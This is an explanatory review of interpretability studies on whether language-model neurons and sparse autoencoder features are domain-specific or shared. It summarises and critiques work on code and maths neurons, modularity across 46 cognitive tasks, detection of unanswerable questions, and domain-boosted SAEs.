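| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 81.4 | 82.4 | 79.1 |

The MLP neurons are clearly important for code and much less important for anything else, although removing them harmed mathematics somewhat. The attention neurons aren't specific to code, since removing them harmed one mathematics test more than either programming test. Some of this is due to the filter, which excludes more attention neurons than MLP neurons because more attention neurons are shared with general text.

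Without the filter, switching off as few as ten neurons of one kind per layer severely damaged the model's output in general. The top of the unfiltered rankings therefore includes neurons that the model needs for almost any text.

A domain can also be much narrower than a subject. Wang and colleagues selected ten neurons per layer for Python comprehensions, which build a list in one line. Switching these neurons off reduced the number of MBPP+ solutions containing a comprehension from 55 to 16. They say the solutions mostly remained correct, but they checked only those that still contained a comprehension. Several of their examples from the modified model are broken code, including a function that should square every number in a list but instead squares a single undefined variable. The neurons affect comprehensions, but when they are off, the model doesn't reliably write the same program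 another way.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared far more tasks and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
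- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as deciding whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring what someone feels or wants.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. One pair is about how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to choosing the right answer over the other one. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons in the whole model (between 1,311 and 2,523), then calculated how much these sets of neurons overlapped for every pair of tasks. They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

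Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 0.129, compared with 0.030 for pairs from different domains. The difference was significant in all six models and all four domains. A clustering program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains. Its grouping scored 0.78 for agreement with the domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

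However, "modular" is a strong word for these numbers. If two sets have the same size, an overlap of 0.129 means they share 23% of their neurons, and 0.030 means they share 6%. Two tasks in the same domain therefore differ in most of their top neurons. Tasks from different domains overlap little, but about 60 times as much as random sets would. The separation also weakens as the sets grow.

| Share of neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance |
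|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.128 | 0.024 | 5.4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.030 | 4.3 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.047 | 2.1 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.141 | 0.102 | 1.4 | 0.026 |

The neurons that affect the answer most are the most domain-specific, and lower-ranked neurons are involved in a wider range of tasks. Chance explains some, but not most, of the rise in the last row.

Han and colleagues also tested how the top neurons for one task affect accuracy on another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in the pair. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

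| Neurons taken from | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The result for social reasoning wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The drops are also large partly because the replacement activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing activations with their averages, which only removes information, reduced accuracy within domains by 8.0 points for formal reasoning and about 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy in other domains fell by about 0.6 points in each case. The drops were still larger within domains than in other domains, but for physical and social reasoning both were small.

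### What makes tasks in a domain overlap

Tasks in the same domain could share neurons because they need the same kind of reasoning or because their prompts look alike. Some of the tasks are near-duplicates. Addition appears with two and three numbers, each in digits and in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with words like "this" and "these". Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues say that less similar tasks, such as arithmetic and code, also share neurons, but the average of 0.129 includes both closely related and less similar pairs.

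They tried to rule out similar wording as the explanation by measuring prompt similarity in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings. None of these measures grouped the tasks into the four domains nearly as well as the neurons did. The best, sentence embeddings, scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. Tasks in the same domain also had higher neuron overlap than their prompt similarity predicted, although this effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence embeddings than after controlling for shared words.

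As another control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not most of the others. It separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the separation depends on being able to solve the tasks, which is plausible. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so its attribution scores on those tasks are weak evidence of how it would organise a real solution. A larger model may also represent the templates more distinctly, which could explain some of the separation. A more direct test would put physical and social questions into the same template and check whether the model still uses different neurons.

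The study also provides some evidence of universality across models. Pairs of tasks that overlapped strongly in one model tended to do so in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models. This shows that the models divide the tasks among their neurons in similar ways, which fits the weak form of universality that Chughtai and colleagues described. The correlation doesn't show that any neuron in one model has a counterpart in another.

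Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems, because it emerges in brains and language models under very different pressures. Brains have to save energy, for instance, while nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. They propose that separate neurons stop different computations from interfering, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. The argument has two weak points. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in brain scanners, so their assignment to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they aren't fully independent of human brains. If people discuss physics and feelings in different kinds of text, a model could learn to separate them for that reason alone.

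### Whether the two studies conflict

One study emphasises sharing and the other separation, but they measured different things.

| | Wang and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention and MLP neurons | MLP neurons only |
| Domains | Mathematics, code, general text | Language; formal, physical and social reasoning |
| Tokens examined | All tokens of generated answers or running text | The last token of each prompt |
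| What ranks a neuron high | A large contribution to its layer's output | A large effect on choosing one answer over another |
| Where the top neurons come from | An equal share from every layer | Anywhere in the model |
| MLP overlap at 1% | 0.085 among three sets | 0.098 within and 0.047 across domains, between two sets |

The MLP neurons that Wang and colleagues selected for different domains overlap more than those that Han and colleagues selected for tasks in the same domain, although the figures in the last row look similar. Wang and colleagues' figure is the overlap of three sets, which is never larger than the overlap of any two of them. If three equally large sets have an overlap of 0.085, pairs of them must have an average overlap of at least about 0.12.

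The selection rules probably explain most of this. A neuron that helps process English grammar, for example, would rank high in the first study for any domain with English text, because it contributes to its layer's output on nearly every token. In the second study, it would score zero if it were equally active whether Ali wins or loses. Comparing paired prompts removes the neurons that both prompts use equally, which are the ones different domains are most likely to share. The first study keeps them unless the researchers filter them out.

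Whether sharing counts as cross-domain also depends on how a study defines its domains. Wang and colleagues treat mathematics and code as separate domains, while Han and colleagues put both under formal reasoning. Sharing between mathematics and code would therefore count as cross-domain in the first study but not in the second.

The results are compatible because a model can process text with general-purpose neurons and decide between answers with more specialised ones. Both studies also found that most of the top MLP neurons differ between domains, as Li and Subramani found for neuron circuits. Only Wang and colleagues measured attention neurons, so the second study does not test their highest figure.

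### Detecting unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a model represents one abstract property in the same way across subjects, which overlap can't show. The property was answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and publicly available SAEs with about 131,000 features each.

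They searched for single SAE features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the same examples. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, so it isn't limited to the directions in the SAE's dictionary.

On new SQuAD questions, the best SAE features at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the probe reached about 0.9. The best of 131,000 random features would reach only about 0.55 on 2,000 examples, so searching many features does not by itself explain the 0.8. The probe's advantage is unsurprising because training adjusts thousands of its weights, while a detector with one SAE feature fits only a scale and a threshold.

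Heindrich and colleagues then applied the same detectors to four other datasets without changing them.

| Dataset | Why a question is unanswerable | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the information | A few SAE features did as well as the probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage | The SAE features did badly |
| Equations | The final equation contains a variable with no value | Several SAE features and the probe did well |
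| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a person with an invented name | A few SAE features did well, but the probe did badly |

So neither method transferred reliably. Results were generally worse at layer 20. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could also make them considerably worse, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions are all of one artificial kind. Five other versions of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so the wording of the instructions wasn't the cause.

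Some of the successes are also of limited use, because a researcher who has only SQuAD can't tell which of the top features will work on celebrities. Finding out requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which could be used to train a new detector instead. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with an accuracy above 0.8 in every case. At layer 20, the features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those selected using SQuAD. The model therefore has information about answerability in each domain, but the evidence for a single general feature is weak.

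One explanation, which Heindrich and colleagues consider likely, is that the SAE split a general feature into several narrow ones. But a probe on raw activations, which doesn't depend on how an SAE splits features, also failed to transfer reliably. This suggests that splitting doesn't fully explain the problem. Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot, so small differences in direction that don't matter on SQuAD seem to matter on those datasets.

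Answerability may also be several concepts for the model, even though it is one for people. Noticing that a variable has no value requires comparing symbols within the prompt, while noticing that a name is unfamiliar requires knowledge from training. A model could use entirely separate features for these two tasks. To find out, researchers could train a probe on four of the datasets and test it on the fifth. A shortcut that works in only one dataset wouldn't help the probe much, so success on the fifth would be good evidence of a shared direction.

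Transfer may be easier when the property is more closely tied to particular words. Heindrich and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues used SAE features to detect text about biological weapons, and in some settings those features also worked well in other languages. Unlike unanswerable questions, which no list of words can identify, this topic has a fairly small, distinctive vocabulary.

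### Features that a general SAE misses

An SAE's dictionary depends on its training text as well as on the model, so a model may have a feature for some subject that the dictionary lacks. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of the tokens in chemistry texts, and chemistry makes up 0.1% of the SAE's training text. The feature is then active on one training token in 20,000. Leaving it out adds very little to the reconstruction error, so the SAE will probably use the dictionary entry for something more common. If the SAE trained only on chemistry, the same feature would be active on one token in 20, and leaving it out would add 1,000 times as much error.

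Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how much a general SAE misses in this way. They kept the general SAE fixed and trained a small second SAE to reconstruct its errors in one domain. The error is **x** − **x̂**, where **x** is the model's list of activations and **x̂** is the general SAE's reconstruction. Adding the two SAEs' outputs gives a better reconstruction of **x**. The second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active at each token, compared with about 50 for the general SAE.

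They did this for Qwen-2.5-7B, using a general SAE they had trained on educational web pages, and for Llama-3.1-8B, using a published one. The table shows explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

| Domain | Qwen, general SAE | With second SAE | Llama, general SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian texts | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
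| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The Qwen SAE described the model's activations much less well on Russian than on general text, where its explained variance was 0.719. The second SAE closed that gap. When Koriagin and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations on Russian text with the reconstructions, adding the second SAE reduced the prediction error by 56%.

Qwen didn't change, so the information that the second SAE recovered was already in the activations. The general SAE had failed to represent it. Anyone who searched only the general SAE for features of Russian grammar could have wrongly concluded that Qwen had few of them.

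The improvement can't all come from domain-specific features, because no SAE is perfect and extra features would help to reconstruct almost any text. Training a second SAE on the general SAE's errors on general text would show how much improvement to expect from added capacity alone. But Koriagin and colleagues found that the new features for United Nations debates mostly pointed in different directions from the existing ones, which suggests that they weren't simply duplicates.

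The training text strongly shapes the dictionary. When Koriagin and colleagues continued training the whole Qwen SAE on United Nations debates, its explained variance rose to 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text. Larger dictionaries reduce this conflict between domains, but the researchers cite an estimate by Adly Templeton and colleagues that reliably capturing rare concepts would take billions of features.

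The alternative is to train a separate SAE for each subject. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs on the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and others on the abstracts of 153,000 machine-learning papers. They found features for scientific concepts, from niche topics to ideas that span several disciplines. Other features represented properties of the writing that need not relate to either subject, such as humour or criticism of a theory.

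Many features formed families, in which a broad "parent" feature tended to be active whenever one of several narrower "child" features was. In the smallest astronomy SAE, a typical parent appeared with its children about 11 times as often as the children appeared with one another. Whether a dictionary seems general or specialised therefore depends partly on whether one looks at parent or child features.

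These SAEs decompose embeddings, each a single list of numbers that summarises a whole abstract. They show which properties an embedding model distinguishes, not which features a language model uses as it predicts each token. The same embedding model produced both sets of embeddings, so the directions of astronomy and machine-learning features can be compared without first rotating one set to match the other. But as with SAEs for different models, a low match would mean little without a control, which here would be a second SAE for each subject, trained from a different random seed.

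The text used to train an SAE can also make the model's features seem more or less general than they are. An SAE trained on general text may use one coarse feature for technical terms in both chemistry and law, even though the model represents them separately. An SAE trained only on chemistry may learn a version of a widely shared feature that fits chemistry especially well, so the feature seems specific to that subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained on narrow collections of text and note that general text would require considerably larger dictionaries.

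When a general SAE has no feature for some property, a linear probe on the raw activations is a quick first check. If the probe detects the property on new examples, the activations contain the information and the SAE either missed it or spread it over several features. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the property, or it may represent it in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't detect.
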